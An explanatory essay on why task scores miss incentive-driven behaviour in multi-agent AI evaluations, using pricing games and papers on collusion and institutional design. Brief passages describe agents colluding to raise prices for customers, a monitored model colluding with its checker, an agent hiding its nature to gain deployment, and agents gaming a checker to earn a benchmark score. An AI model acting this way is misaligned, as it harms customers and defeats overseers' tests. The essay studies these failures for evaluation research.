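# Incentives in the evaluation of AI agents, and the coordination that task scores miss

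## What an agent evaluation fixes and what it leaves open

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a booking system, and run in a loop. The model reads the state of its surroundings, picks an action, receives the result and picks the next action. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a procedure for checking the results. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the agent completes. On SWE-bench Verified, for instance, an agent has to repair real faults in open-source software. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scores 95.5 per cent on it, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' own documents.

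That figure describes one agent working alone on a piece of code. Developers also run agents in groups. Anthropic designed Claude Fable 5.2, a model it released in November 2026, to coordinate more than 1,000 agents at a time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Other agents may meet as strangers, such as one acting for a buyer and another for a seller. What an agent does depends partly on what it gains from the outcome, who the others are and whether agreements hold. One proposal is therefore that an evaluation of several agents should state what each of them gains and vary it to see what changes. Judging that proposal starts with listing what a test has to specify and what current tests already specify.

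### The parts of a multi-agent test

Two neighbouring shops that sell umbrellas might each have an agent that runs the shop, ordering stock and setting a price every morning. Anyone testing the two agents has six decisions to make.

- The task is what the agents have to do, with the tools and information they need for it: keep umbrellas in stock and serve whoever comes in.
- The reward rule turns outcomes into a reward for each agent. An owner might judge the agent by its own shop's profit, by the profit of both shops together, or by the number of customers it wins.
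- The co-players are the other agents whose actions affect an agent's result. The neighbour could run on the same model, on a competitor's model, or on a script that copies yesterday's price.
- Information here means what the agents know about each other and about the test: the neighbour's price and costs, and how many days the exercise will last.
- Communication is whether they can exchange messages, and who else reads them.
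- Enforcement is whether anything makes a promise stick, and whether anyone punishes a deal that the law forbids.

The reward rule, together with the penalties and enforcement that affect the reward, makes up the incentive structure.

A tester who cares about competence will specify the task in detail and decide whether agents have a message channel when setting up the software. The instructions may give the reward rule a single line or leave it out, and enforcement is easy to forget. A task-only evaluation scores success on the task and neither states nor varies what each agent gains. An incentive-varied evaluation keeps the task fixed and compares behaviour under two or more incentive structures.

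### Payoffs, equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, has terms for the missing parts. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player. As an invented example, suppose each shop pays 2 euros per umbrella and its agent can charge either 5 or 6 euros. Each day, 100 customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. The table gives the daily payoffs of agents A and B under three reward rules.

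| Prices (A, B) | Own profit | Joint profit | Customers won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 200, 200 | 400, 400 | 50, 50 |
| 5 and 6 | 300, 0 | 300, 300 | 100, 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 150, 150 | 300, 300 | 50, 50 |

In the first case, each agent tries to maximize its own profit. If B charges 6, A earns 300 by charging 5 and 200 by matching. If B charges 5, A earns 150 by matching and nothing by charging 6. A therefore does better by charging 5 whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both charge 5 and earn 150, although both would have earned 200 at 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by confessing whatever the other does, but both get longer sentences than if they had kept quiet. The pair of low prices is an equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own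 choice.

The calculation changes if the shops meet again tomorrow. Game theorists call a single encounter a one-shot game and a series of encounters a repeated game. Suppose each agent charges 6 euros until the other undercuts it, and 5 euros from then on. An agent that undercuts earns 300 euros today and 150 on every later day, while an agent that holds the price earns 200 a day. If the chance of another day is always two in three, the game lasts three days on average, and either strategy earns an average of 600 euros. If the chance is any higher, holding the price pays more, and the high price also becomes an equilibrium, even if the shops never communicate. This no longer works if the agents know which day is the last. Nothing deters them from undercutting on that day, so nothing deters them the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Whether agents know how long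 a test lasts can therefore change what a well-reasoning agent does in it.

The joint-profit rule removes the temptation to undercut, since undercutting lowers the total that both agents share. Under the rule that counts customers, every gain for one agent is a loss for the other. The own-profit rule lies between these extremes. Both agents do better with 200 each than with 150 each, but their interests conflict over who gets the 300. Game theorists call such situations mixed-motive. The task is the same under every rule, and a scorer who counts the umbrellas sold by the two shops together records 100 a day in every row of the table.

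At 6 euros the shops cooperate, in the sense that both do better than they would by acting separately, but their customers pay a euro more for each umbrella. Economists call a price supracompetitive when it is higher than independent competition would produce. A competition authority that found an agreement behind such a price would not regard the cooperation as a success.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

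*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the failures of agent groups by whether the agents' objectives are identical, mixed or opposed, and by whether we want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a bad outcome that occurs when agents share a goal but fail to fit their actions together. Team-mates who win or lose together share a goal in this strict sense, but two agents competing for a prize that only one can win do not. In one of the report's own experiments, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to follow the US convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another to follow the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies. The researchers built in the clash deliberately,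 so the failure rate is weak evidence about real traffic, but either convention would have worked if both copies had followed it.

Conflict is the type of failure that occurs among agents with mixed motives. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly, as any outcome that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. This includes war, lawsuits and overfishing. Their example is GovSim, a benchmark in which language-model agents draw on a shared resource such as a fish stock. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested prevented collapse in only 54 per cent of cases.

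Collusion is the opposite problem, in which agents cooperate when they should not. The standard case is a market, and the report cites German petrol stations, where margins in two-seller markets rose 28 per cent after stations adopted pricing algorithms. Agents with identical objectives can also collude, if their shared objective conflicts with the interests of the people they serve. This matters for safety methods that use one model to check another, because they rely on the two not working together. Identifying collusion therefore requires stating what the system was for, and formal measures of collusion start from that statement.

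In the umbrella shop example, whether the agents have failed depends on their incentives. Charging 5 euros each is a failure if one company owns both shops and rewards the agents on joint profit, but the public wants those same prices if the owners are competitors.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. But conflict and collusion stem from the agents' objectives, so more capable agents may produce worse outcomes. They also concede that some multi-agent failures have little to do with incentives and come from incompetence or from weaknesses an attacker can exploit, so a test that varies incentives would not catch all of them.

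### What existing tests record

A survey done for a college class gives a rough count of the papers that study each of these failures. Its author searched Google Scholar for papers on evaluating multi-agent language-model systems and had OpenAI's o1 model screen the first 500 results. The author then read the 85 papers that o1 passed, mostly just the abstracts, and kept 29. Two more papers came from reference lists and one from colleagues. Of these 32 papers, 26 measure miscoordination, about half measure conflict and five measure collusion, with some measuring more than one.

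All five collusion papers use party games. Three build on Avalon or Werewolf, in which secret teams try to eliminate each other, and two build on word-guessing games. Because the rules of these games call for deception, a high score is evidence that an agent is capable of deception but weak evidence of its propensity to deceive when nobody has asked it to.

One person did all the sorting for this count, the check on o1's screening covered 30 papers, and the references stop in 2025. Google Scholar also misses much of what safety researchers publish on blogs. Still, the gap of 26 to five is wide enough that a good deal of error would not close it, so most of the testing was on the failure that Hammond and colleagues expect to shrink.

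Sorting tests by failure type leaves open what they write down when a run ends. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, audited benchmarks on four dimensions:

- task success;
- parallel efficiency, meaning how much faster the team finishes than a single agent working step by step, and how much of its members' activity serves the task;
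- collaboration quality, for example how many messages merely repeat others;
- protocol overhead, meaning the share of text spent on delegating and messaging, how far one bad message spreads, and related safety properties.

Zhang counts a benchmark as made for multi-agent systems if it reports at least three of the four. Most in the audit, including the coding and web-browsing benchmarks, report only the first, task success. MultiAgentBench, designed for agent teams, adds part of the second and third, while TAMAS, also designed for agent teams, covers only safety. Zhang argues that a system can raise its success rate by starting more agents and letting them all try, and a success score does not distinguish this from better teamwork. The audit uses a hand-picked pool of 84 works, 18 of them benchmarks, with a cutoff of 4 May 2026, so it does not estimate the share of all benchmarks with this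 defect.

Even a benchmark that reported all four would leave the agents' incentives unspecified. An evaluator can compute speed-up, message redundancy and overhead from a log of the run without knowing what any agent stood to gain. Zhang's reporting checklist includes rewards, but these are the signals developers use to train the system, and two agents trained on the same team reward can still end up working for rival shops.

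*MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark for collaboration between agents, began by sampling 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks that developers use to evaluate agent teams. In GAIA and SWE-bench Verified, 98 per cent of the sampled tasks were single pieces of work or mostly one step after another, compared with 74 per cent in Terminal-Bench 2.0. A team can do well on such tasks with little coordination.

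Chen and colleagues therefore built 48 tasks in business operations and software engineering whose parts depend on one another. One branch of the work produces something that another branch needs, or two branches change the same records. The tested system decides how to divide the work. Automatic checks of the final files and records produce two scores. The Progress Score is the average fraction of a task's goals achieved, and the Resolved Rate is the share of tasks completed in full without damaging anything that should have stayed unchanged.

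Four multi-agent systems and one single agent were each run on two underlying models, and no combination resolved more than three of the 48 tasks (6.25 per cent). The best team, Meta-Team, reached Progress Scores of 22.6 and 23.9 per cent, against 17.7 and 21.9 for the single agent. The other three teams did worse than the single agent. Each combination had only one attempt per task, so a difference of one resolved task is not meaningful, and Meta-Team's small lead in progress is also uncertain. The individual runs are more informative. In one, different workers in the same team produced training bookings and calendar entries that disagreed for six of 20 volunteers. In another, the workers' market place allocations and inspections were each internally consistent, but 39 of the 48 inspections contradicted the allocations they should have followed.

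MAC-Bench gives all its agents a common objective, so Chen and colleagues can read a mismatch between bookings and calendar as miscoordination or lack of skill. If the two workers had belonged to separate contractors, each paid for its own part, the same six mismatches could have come from their separate incentives, and the Progress Score would have been the same.

Developers' own tests matter more than academic ones for decisions about release. They appear in system cards, which developers publish with a new model to report its capabilities and safety tests. Anderson (2026) wrote in August, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, that these cards contain almost no multi-agent evaluations. The two exceptions he named were Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses, and some basic capability tests in the card for Anthropic's Claude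 Opus 5.

The claim is too strong for capability tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 already gives a multi-agent score of 86.57 per cent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The score was corrected from 86.81 after a check found answers obtained in unintended ways. For Claude Mythos 5, R&D World lists BrowseComp scores of 93.3 per cent with several agents and 88.0 with one, and for Claude Opus 4.8 the figures are 88.5 and 84.3. Another Anthropic card has a section on multi-agent search, and the card for Opus 5 includes multi-agent orchestration among its capability tests.

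In the BrowseComp tests, teams of agents look for one right answer together, and the score is the share of answers they find. The gain of four or five points could come from better division of labour or simply from more searching, which is the confusion Zhang describes. The corrected claim therefore still supports Anderson's larger complaint that evaluations do not measure how groups of agents tend to behave, because among the tests named here, only Vending-Bench Arena sets agents' interests against each other. His statement also reflects a count made in August, so it does not cover the cards for models Anthropic has released since then. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) records the release of two such models on 9 November.

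## The argument that a task score cannot reveal a strategy

Most tests of agent teams, unlike Vending-Bench Arena, don't give the agents conflicting interests. This matters only if conflicting interests would have changed what the testers saw. The argument that they would have rests on three premises.

1. Agents that pursue goals act differently under different rewards.
2. Agents with different strategies can earn the same task score.
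3. The incentives that agents meet in use differ from those in the test.
4. A task score from one incentive structure therefore does not show how the agents will behave under another.

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan for what a player will do in every situation that could come up, including those that never do. A test records only what the agent did in the situations that the test produced.

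### Rewards and behaviour

Economists often study the effect of rewards as a problem of delegation. A principal gives a task to an agent, who knows things the principal cannot see and may want something different. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this framework to language models, including systems in which one model supervises others and assigns them parts of a task.

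Their worked example is a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard the worker digs. The mine yields either 2,000 or 500 dollars, and hard work raises the chance of the larger sum from one third to two thirds. Under a fixed wage, the worker bears the cost of the effort and gains nothing from it, so he shirks. Expecting this, the owner pays the lowest possible wage, which is zero, and expects to earn 1,000 dollars. A bonus paid only after a good find makes hard work worthwhile. With a bonus of 100 dollars, the owner's expected profit from the same worker and mine rises to about 1,433 dollars. (If effort costs the worker 10 dollars, as in the paper's diagram, a bonus of 30 would be enough, because working hard adds a third of the bonus to his expected pay.)

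A British fruit farm made a similar change with real workers. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul studied its records for the summer of 2002 in *Relative and Absolute Incentives* (2004), and published the final version in 2005 as *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*. For the first 54 picking days, the farm paid its pickers relative to one another. The rate per kilogram was a set hourly sum divided by the average amount that workers on that field picked per hour. A picker who matched the average earned the set sum whatever the average was, and anyone who sped up lowered the rate for everybody else. For the next 54 days, the farm paid a piece rate, which was a fixed price per kilogram set in advance.

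The average worker's output per hour was at least 50 per cent higher under the piece rate, and the quality of the picking did not fall. The 142 workers in the sample each picked under both schemes, so the study compares the same people before and after. Management announced the switch on the day it took effect, and no other farm practice changed. But this was one switch on one farm, so anything else that changed at midsummer could also explain the result. Bandiera and colleagues adjusted for changing worker, field and farm conditions. They also found that under relative pay, people picked less when more of their friends were in the field, while under the piece rate the presence of friends made no difference. A change in the weather would not easily explain that pattern.

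If every picker had cared only about his or her own pay, the switch should hardly have mattered. In the study's simplest model, with N equally able workers, selfish effort under relative pay is √(1 − 1/N) times effort under the piece rate, or 98.7 per cent in a field of 40 people. The real pickers held back far more than this, although less than they would have done to maximize the welfare of the whole group. Bandiera and colleagues estimate that the average worker weighted his or her own benefit about twice as heavily as the benefits to all the others. They do not try to determine why. The pickers may have cared about each other, or they may have feared that others would stop holding back if they did, and either motive could produce the same record of kilograms per hour.

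A sceptic can accept all this about people and doubt that it applies to language models, which may not maximize anything. Rauba and colleagues reply that people depart from textbook rationality too, and that economists assume it as a deliberate simplification. They add that the simplification may suit models better than people, because developers train and deploy models to optimize objective functions. But training a model to pass coding tests does not by itself make it try to maximize a profit figure in a prompt, which weakens this last argument.

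But the premise requires only that behaviour shifts when rewards do, which is a weaker claim than the one Rauba and colleagues defend. The pickers' behaviour shifted a great deal, even though it fitted neither the selfish prediction nor the fully cooperative one. It takes experiments to find out whether language models respond to stated payoffs at all.

### Two sellers with the same score

Suppose two sellers offer the same product. Each has a unit cost of 1 and can charge 3 or 2.6. Ten units sell in every round. The cheaper seller sells all ten, and if their prices are equal, each sells five. If both charge 3, each earns a margin of 2 on five units, for a total of 10. If both charge 2.6, each earns 8. If one undercuts the other, it earns 16 and its rival earns nothing.

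An evaluator wants to know whether an agent can run such a shop. She scripts the rival to always charge 2.6 and runs the test for 100 rounds. The task score is the share of rounds in which the agent posts a valid price and delivers everything its customers order.

Two agents take the test. The discounter always charges 2.6, while the holder charges 3 until its rival undercuts it and 2.6 from then on. Both get a task score of 100 per cent. If the evaluator also looks at profit, she finds 800 for the discounter and 792 for the holder, which earned nothing in the first round and 8 in each of the other 99. She could easily dismiss this 1 per cent gap, and if she drew any conclusion from it, it would be that the discounter is the slightly better trader.

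When each agent is paired with a copy of itself, two discounters earn 800 each. Two holders never undercut each other, so they charge 3 in all 100 rounds and earn 1,000 each. Their customers pay 3,000 in total, while the discounters' customers pay 2,600. The extra 400 equals what the two holders together earn above the discounters. Every order still arrives, so the task score is again 100 per cent.

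By reading the log, the evaluator could have distinguished the holder, which charged 3 in round one, from the discounter, but she could not have distinguished the discounter from a third agent, the copier. The copier charges 2.6 in the first round and afterwards whatever its rival charged in the previous round. Against the script, it charges the same price as the discounter in every round. Against a rival that always charges 3, the discounter undercuts in every round and earns 1,600, while the copier undercuts only in the first round, then charges 3, and earns 1,006. Even a careful reading of the first log would not have revealed this difference, because the rival in it never charged 3.

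A better objection is that evaluators can record much more about software than a farmer can about fruit pickers, including the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Rauba and colleagues answer that keeping a supervisor fully informed is impractical in a system of several agents, because each agent receives information for its own part of the task and does not automatically share it. Every agent would have to expose each search, tool call and line of reasoning, and the supervisor would have to process all of it. A human supervisor lacks the time, and a supervising model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and tends to lose information when the text is long. A model's written reasoning also does not always match the computation behind its answer.

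This is persuasive for a large team on a long job, but much less so for a pricing test of 100 rounds, where someone could read every line. The evaluator is limited in the small test because the agent may never have considered what it would do against a more generous rival. In that case its reasoning won't contain the answer, and the direct way to find out is to run the agent against such a rival.

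### The same sales under three reward rules

So far each seller has worked for its own profit, and only the rival has changed. An owner could instead reward an agent for its lead over the rival, or a company that owns both shops could reward the agents for their combined profit. The table shows one agent's reward under each rule.

| Own price, rival's price | Own profit | Own profit minus rival's | Pooled profit |
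|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 2.6, 3 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 3, 2.6 | 0 | −16 | 16 |
| 2.6, 2.6 | 8 | 0 | 16 |

In a single round scored by own profit, the low price is better whatever the rival does, as it was for the umbrella shops. Game theorists call such a choice strictly dominant. The low price is also strictly dominant when the score is relative profit, since it scores 16 rather than 0 if the rival prices high, and 0 rather than −16 if the rival prices low.

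If the agents pool their earnings, the high price becomes the better choice, though less decisively than the low price was without pooling. If one agent charges 3, the other brings the total to 20 by matching it and only 16 by undercutting. If one charges 2.6, the total is 16 either way. The high price is therefore weakly dominant: it is never worse and sometimes better. But both agents charging 2.6 is also an equilibrium, because neither can raise the total by changing its own price alone. The agents could stay there and collect 16 a round when 20 was available, which would be miscoordination in the strict sense.

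When play continues, own profit and relative profit no longer recommend the same thing. Suppose that after every round there is a probability p of another, and that the rival is a holder. An agent scored on own profit that keeps its price at 3 earns 10 in every round, which comes to 10/(1 − p) on average. If it undercuts, it earns 16 once and 8 in every later round, or 16 + 8p/(1 − p). Multiplying both sums by 1 − p shows that holding the price pays at least as well when

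10 ≥ 16(1 − p) + 8p, that is, when p ≥ (16 − 10)/(16 − 8) = 0.75.

At that probability or higher, two holders gain nothing by undercutting each other, as long as neither knows which round is the last. The same condition applied to the umbrella shops.

For agents scored on relative profit, no value of p is high enough to make holding the price worthwhile. Undercutting brings 16 once and zero afterwards, while holding the price brings zero throughout, so later rounds provide no reward for restraint. A tester who compared own profit and relative profit in single rounds would see well-reasoning agents charge 2.6 under both, and might conclude that the reward rule made no difference. She would see the difference only if she let the game continue.

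### Incentives in the test and in use

A developer tests a model and then releases it to many customers, who each choose what to reward, such as profit or market share. To answer the objection that tests need only be realistic, the evaluator could copy the incentives of one intended use. That works for a system with a single known use, but it leaves out all the other uses of a general-purpose model.

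Copying the reward rule does not reproduce the other agents either. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, sets out formally how other agents change the problem. A single agent acting in the world is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, in which taking action a in state s moves the world to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities and the rewards do not depend on the agent's policy π, its rule for choosing actions. Once other people or programs respond to what the agent does, the probabilities become P_π(s′ | s, a) and vary with the policy. The problem is then a Markov game, in which several players change their policies in response to one another.

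The two sellers fit this description if the state is the last pair of prices. Against the script, nothing the agent does affects the rival's next price. But a holder that is still charging 3 will charge 2.6 tomorrow if the agent charges 2.6 today. The agent's reward is its own profit in both cases, but against the holder, the price it chooses today affects what it can earn tomorrow. Co-players can therefore change what an agent gains from an action even when the reward rule is the same as in the test.

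Trivedi and colleagues expect three kinds of response after a system is released. People change their habits, as job applicants do when they rewrite their CVs for a screening program. Institutions revise their rules, as financial regulators have repeatedly done in response to algorithmic trading. Other algorithms retrain, and pricing programs that learn against each other can arrive at high prices that no designer intended. From this they argue that the harder a system exploits a regularity in past data, the faster others adapt and destroy that regularity, an effect they call self-undermining. This is plausible for markets, where an exploited trader has good reason to adapt. It is less obvious where the other parties are slow or do not notice. The paper's opening story, in which reservation agents fill San Francisco's restaurants with phantom bookings in 2027, is an invented illustration.

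Some evaluations for dangerous capabilities include other parties, but Trivedi and colleagues note that these parties are typically scripted, so behaviour in the test need not settle into the same equilibrium as behaviour in deployment. In the example of the two sellers, the script that always charges 2.6 has this fault. It pulls the holder down to the low price after one round and keeps it there.

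Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that good forecasters could predict the responses of other agents and build them into the test. The release of a capable system creates situations for which no past data exist. People who know that someone is predicting their behaviour may change it. And the number of possible combinations of people, institutions and programs grows too fast for anyone to model them all.

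For these reasons, no test can anticipate everything, but a test with a few well-chosen rivals can still be useful. In the pricing example, an always-high rival and a copy of the agent would be enough to separate all three strategies. The same doubts apply to incentive-varied evaluation, because a team that tests three reward rules has not tested a fourth that a customer may write next year.

Trivedi and colleagues want dynamic evaluation, in which the co-players update their policies as the tested agent acts. They treat an evaluation as a pair (D, μ), where D is the distribution of the agent's interactions and μ is the rule that turns its behaviour into a score. If D stays the same whatever the agent does, the evaluation is static, and adding tasks to D does not change that. In a dynamic evaluation, D depends on the agent's policy, π. The designers then have to decide how the co-players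 learn, how deeply each models the others, and what kind of equilibrium to look for. They also have to make results comparable across runs. According to the paper, no existing approach meets all these requirements.

An agent may also behave differently in a test than in use because it gains from passing. Rauba and colleagues describe an agent that conceals what kind of agent it is to gain trust and deployment, then acts on its own aims later. Economists call this kind of hidden information before a contract adverse selection, and their standard example is a used-car seller who knows the car's faults. Such an agent would have a reason to price like a discounter in front of an evaluator. This can happen without rival sellers, so single-agent scores are also weaker evidence of an agent's strategy.

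### What follows from the premises

If all three premises hold, a score from one incentive structure does not show how agents will behave under another, though it may still be evidence. An agent that cannot keep its shop open against a scripted competitor will probably also fail against a live one. Some changes in incentives also leave the best choice the same, as switching from own profit to relative profit does in a single round.

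The most serious objection comes from people who think that a model trained to be honest and considerate will behave well whatever its owner rewards, and that a group of such models will too. The two holders show how this can fail. Neither lies or breaks an instruction, and each serves its owner faithfully, but they harm customers, whom nobody told either agent to consider. Trivedi and colleagues make the general point that a system can match its specification perfectly and still make things worse among other systems that adapt to it.

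The problem would not arise for a model that put customers first under every reward rule, and the premises allow for such a model. But a test under one incentive structure cannot establish that a model behaves the same way under all of them.

Others expect competition to make agents cooperate, because users will abandon those that don't. Trivedi and colleagues answer that selection favours cooperation only under certain conditions, such as repeated dealings with identifiable partners and a way to punish cheats before the damage grows. They doubt that deployed AI agents will meet those conditions, since many will deal with strangers or through intermediaries. The pricing example suggests a further problem, because the same conditions also help the two holders keep their price up. A market that selected for profit would favour a pair earning 1,000 each over a pair earning 800.

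### Evaluating the model in its institution

Several recent papers therefore propose that evaluators test agents together with the rules they operate under. The most direct is a position paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, which received a spotlight at the AI4GOOD workshop at ICML 2026. It proposes evaluating the "model-in-institution", because agents that are each well aligned can still harm the group or the people around it.

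Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues start with the resources that agents may share when they work side by side, such as computing power, databases or open-source code. The paper calls these artificial commons, by analogy with a village pasture that every herder may use and none has a personal reason to conserve. They can have the same problems as other commons: some agents may take too much or leave the upkeep to others. Punishing them can use up resources or set off chains of retaliation, and a group may fail to restore cooperation once it has broken down.

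The paper focuses on sanctions because they give rules consequences, but it does not call for more punishment. It distinguishes the sanction itself from what makes a sanction understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible. It proposes testing agents in repeated dilemmas while varying the model family, the task, the structure of the resource, the make-up of the group, how rules are enforced, and how cooperation can recover. The aim is to sustain beneficial cooperation rather than maximize all cooperation, an important distinction because two sellers who cooperate can harm their customers.

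Changing the enforcement in the pricing example shows what such a test could detect. If an authority fines sellers who both charge 3, and each seller can expect a fine of f per round, holding the high price earns 10 − f and the condition for sustaining it becomes p ≥ (6 + f)/8. An expected fine of 1 raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.875. A fine of 2 raises it to 1, because high prices then earn no more than low ones. A small difference in the expected fine can therefore decide whether a high price lasts, even with the same agents and the same task. Testing only the models would not show whether high prices could last in a real market.

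The agenda would be hard for evaluators to test in full. With only three settings for each of the six factors, a full comparison would need 729 combinations, even without repeating any. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that interactions in large groups quickly become complex and costly to evaluate, and that they do not yet have all the answers. Evaluators will have to choose a few contrasts, and to do so they need a theory of which rules matter. The pricing example provides one for markets by identifying the expected fine and the chance of meeting again as things to vary.

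Two other papers reach similar positions by other routes. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes moving alignment from the model level to the system level and studying how roles, incentives, observability and accountability shape what agents do. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (November 2026) draws seven design principles from political economy, organizational theory and the study of how groups acquire knowledge, and calls for an empirical programme to compare institutional arrangements systematically. Agreement among several groups makes the proposal influential, but it adds little evidence that the proposal is right, because the papers share much of their reasoning. Testing it would require comparing the same agents under different rules.

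### When a task score is enough

Task-only evaluation can still be appropriate. If one agent works alone, nobody who affects the result adapts to what it does, and its reward is the same as success on the task, then there is no second incentive structure to measure. An agent that fixes a bug in a program, with sound tests to check the fix, comes close to this case. Trivedi and colleagues likewise expect the usual methods to remain effective in narrow domains, and criticize their use in settings where others will respond to the agent.

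Each condition can fail without anyone noticing. An agent can satisfy the checker, and so earn the reward, without doing the work, as happened with some of the BrowseComp answers that led Anthropic to correct a score. An agent that books tables alone in a test meets other booking agents once its developer releases it. An agent that manages a warehouse may deal with suppliers who learn how it orders and raise their prices accordingly.

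The evaluator's question matters as much as the setting. The evaluator of the two sellers asked whether an agent could run a shop, and 100 per cent was a fair answer for the discounter, the holder and the copier. The score is misleading when somebody uses it to predict what customers will pay.

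## What counts as an incentive for a language model

Bandiera and colleagues could study how pay affected fruit pickers because the pickers already wanted money. An evaluator who writes "you earn 10 per sale" into a prompt can't assume the same of a language model, because the model has no living expenses and the 10 exists only as text. Whether agents act differently under different rewards therefore depends on what can serve as a reward for a model. Researchers use the word "incentive" for three different things.

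### Goals, payoffs and training reward

A goal in the prompt, such as maximizing its own profit for an umbrella shop's agent, is an instruction. Changing the goal from profit to market share shows how the model's behavior changes with the user's request. It does not show that the model cares about either, since a model that follows instructions well will pursue whichever goal it is given.

A payoff from the environment is something the test gives or withholds depending on what the agent does. It might be points, credits that keep the agent running, or a kind of work the agent tends to choose. Varying the payoff shows whether an agent takes account of consequences, including those that depend on what a co-player does. But if the prompt also tells the agent to collect as many points as possible, a change in behaviour may show only that the model follows instructions and can calculate which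 action earns the most points.

Training reward is the number developers use to adjust a model's parameters so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. The changes remain after developers stop giving the reward. To compare two rewards, researchers have to train a separate version of the same model with each. The comparison shows how each reward affects behaviour, but not whether either version pursues its reward as a goal.

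An experiment with seven models shows how differently a model can respond to an instruction and to a payoff. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of lives in one country or another. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted at least 88.9 per cent of the rest. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Language models acting as judges compared the texts without seeing the promised outcome.

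Texts written for an outcome in the top third of a model's own ranking beat texts written for one in the bottom third in 51.2 per cent of decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable gain. When the prompt instead stressed the importance of doing well, the texts won 76.8 per cent of comparisons against an ordinary prompt, and 25 of the 28 combinations improved reliably. This shows that the models could write better and that the judges could detect the improvement. Promising to fund something harmful made the texts worse, so the models did not ignore consequences altogether.

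Zhou and Ackerman measured how well models wrote, so a payoff could still affect which actions models choose in a game. But their result shows that an outcome a model says it prefers won't necessarily work as a reward.

### Inducing value in people and in models

Experimental economists faced a version of this problem with people, since they cannot see how much a subject wants something. Vernon Smith's answer was induced-value theory, which uses cash to give worthless objects a known value. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, describes a market in which buyers trade an abstract commodity that the experimenter redeems for money. If a buyer can redeem q units for R(q) and pays a price p for each, her utility is U(R(q) − pq). At the best quantity,

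(R′(q) − p) · U′ = 0.

If she prefers more money to less, U′ is positive and the condition reduces to R′(q) = p. She buys until another unit would bring in less than it costs. If the first three units are worth 5, 4 and 3 euros and the price is 3.50, she buys two, whether she is rich or poor. The experimenter can predict her demand without knowing anything else about her. But if she doesn't care about the money, U′ is zero, every quantity satisfies the original condition, and the experimenter can't use the table of values to predict what she will buy.

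Smith's 1980 paper and his 1982 restatement of the theory set out conditions for this to work, and each condition raises a different difficulty for models.

**Nonsatiation** means that a subject with a free choice always takes more of the reward rather than less. Cash meets this condition for almost everyone. For a model, an evaluator has to check each kind of reward. Even a preference that shows up in the model's choices may not affect how hard it tries, as Zhou and Ackerman found.

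A reward is **salient** if it depends on the subject's actions according to a rule the subject understands, so a fee for turning up does not qualify. A payoff table in a prompt gives a model the rule, but usually no payment follows. Smith thought make-believe profits could be useful if subjects enjoyed earning a higher score, but he warned that the results would be more sensitive to the experimenter, the subjects and the complexity of the task. That warning applies to most payoffs in tests of language models.

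**Dominance** means that the reward outweighs everything else the subject cares about, including the effort of thinking. Smith's remedy was to pay enough, and in two of his markets he added a commission of 5 cents per trade. Larger numbers in a prompt do not reliably have the same effect. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing the payment scheme from the prompt lowered a GPT model's consistency score in choices about risk by only 0.004, while another model, Qwen, chose much less consistently as the stakes rose. The payoff also competes with different influences in a model, because developers train models to be helpful and fair.

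**Privacy** means that subjects know only their own rewards, which keeps envy and sympathy out of their decisions. Testers could easily arrange this for models, but a typical game prompt lists both players' payoffs. Even when a prompt leaves out the numbers, models can fill them in. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) gave models only a ranking of the outcomes, and the models filled in textbook payoffs in their written reasoning.

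Smith's last condition, **parallelism**, is that laboratory results also hold outside the laboratory under similar conditions. He regarded this as a question to answer with field data. It is harder to settle for language models because some can detect when they are being tested.

### A test with two halves

Evaluators cannot assume that these conditions hold for a model, but they can test what would follow if they did. The model's behaviour should change when new payoffs change the game. It should stay the same when the game is only rescaled or retold, for example by multiplying every payoff by ten or using a different story. A model has to pass both tests, because one whose behaviour never depends on payoffs will pass the second, and one that reacts to any change in the prompt will pass the first.

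Kundu and colleagues had nine models play one round of a prisoner's dilemma, with instructions to maximize their own points. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 3 points and the other got none. Some prompts also stated, as a percentage, how similar the other agent's decision-making was to the model's own. When the prompt did not mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected almost every time.

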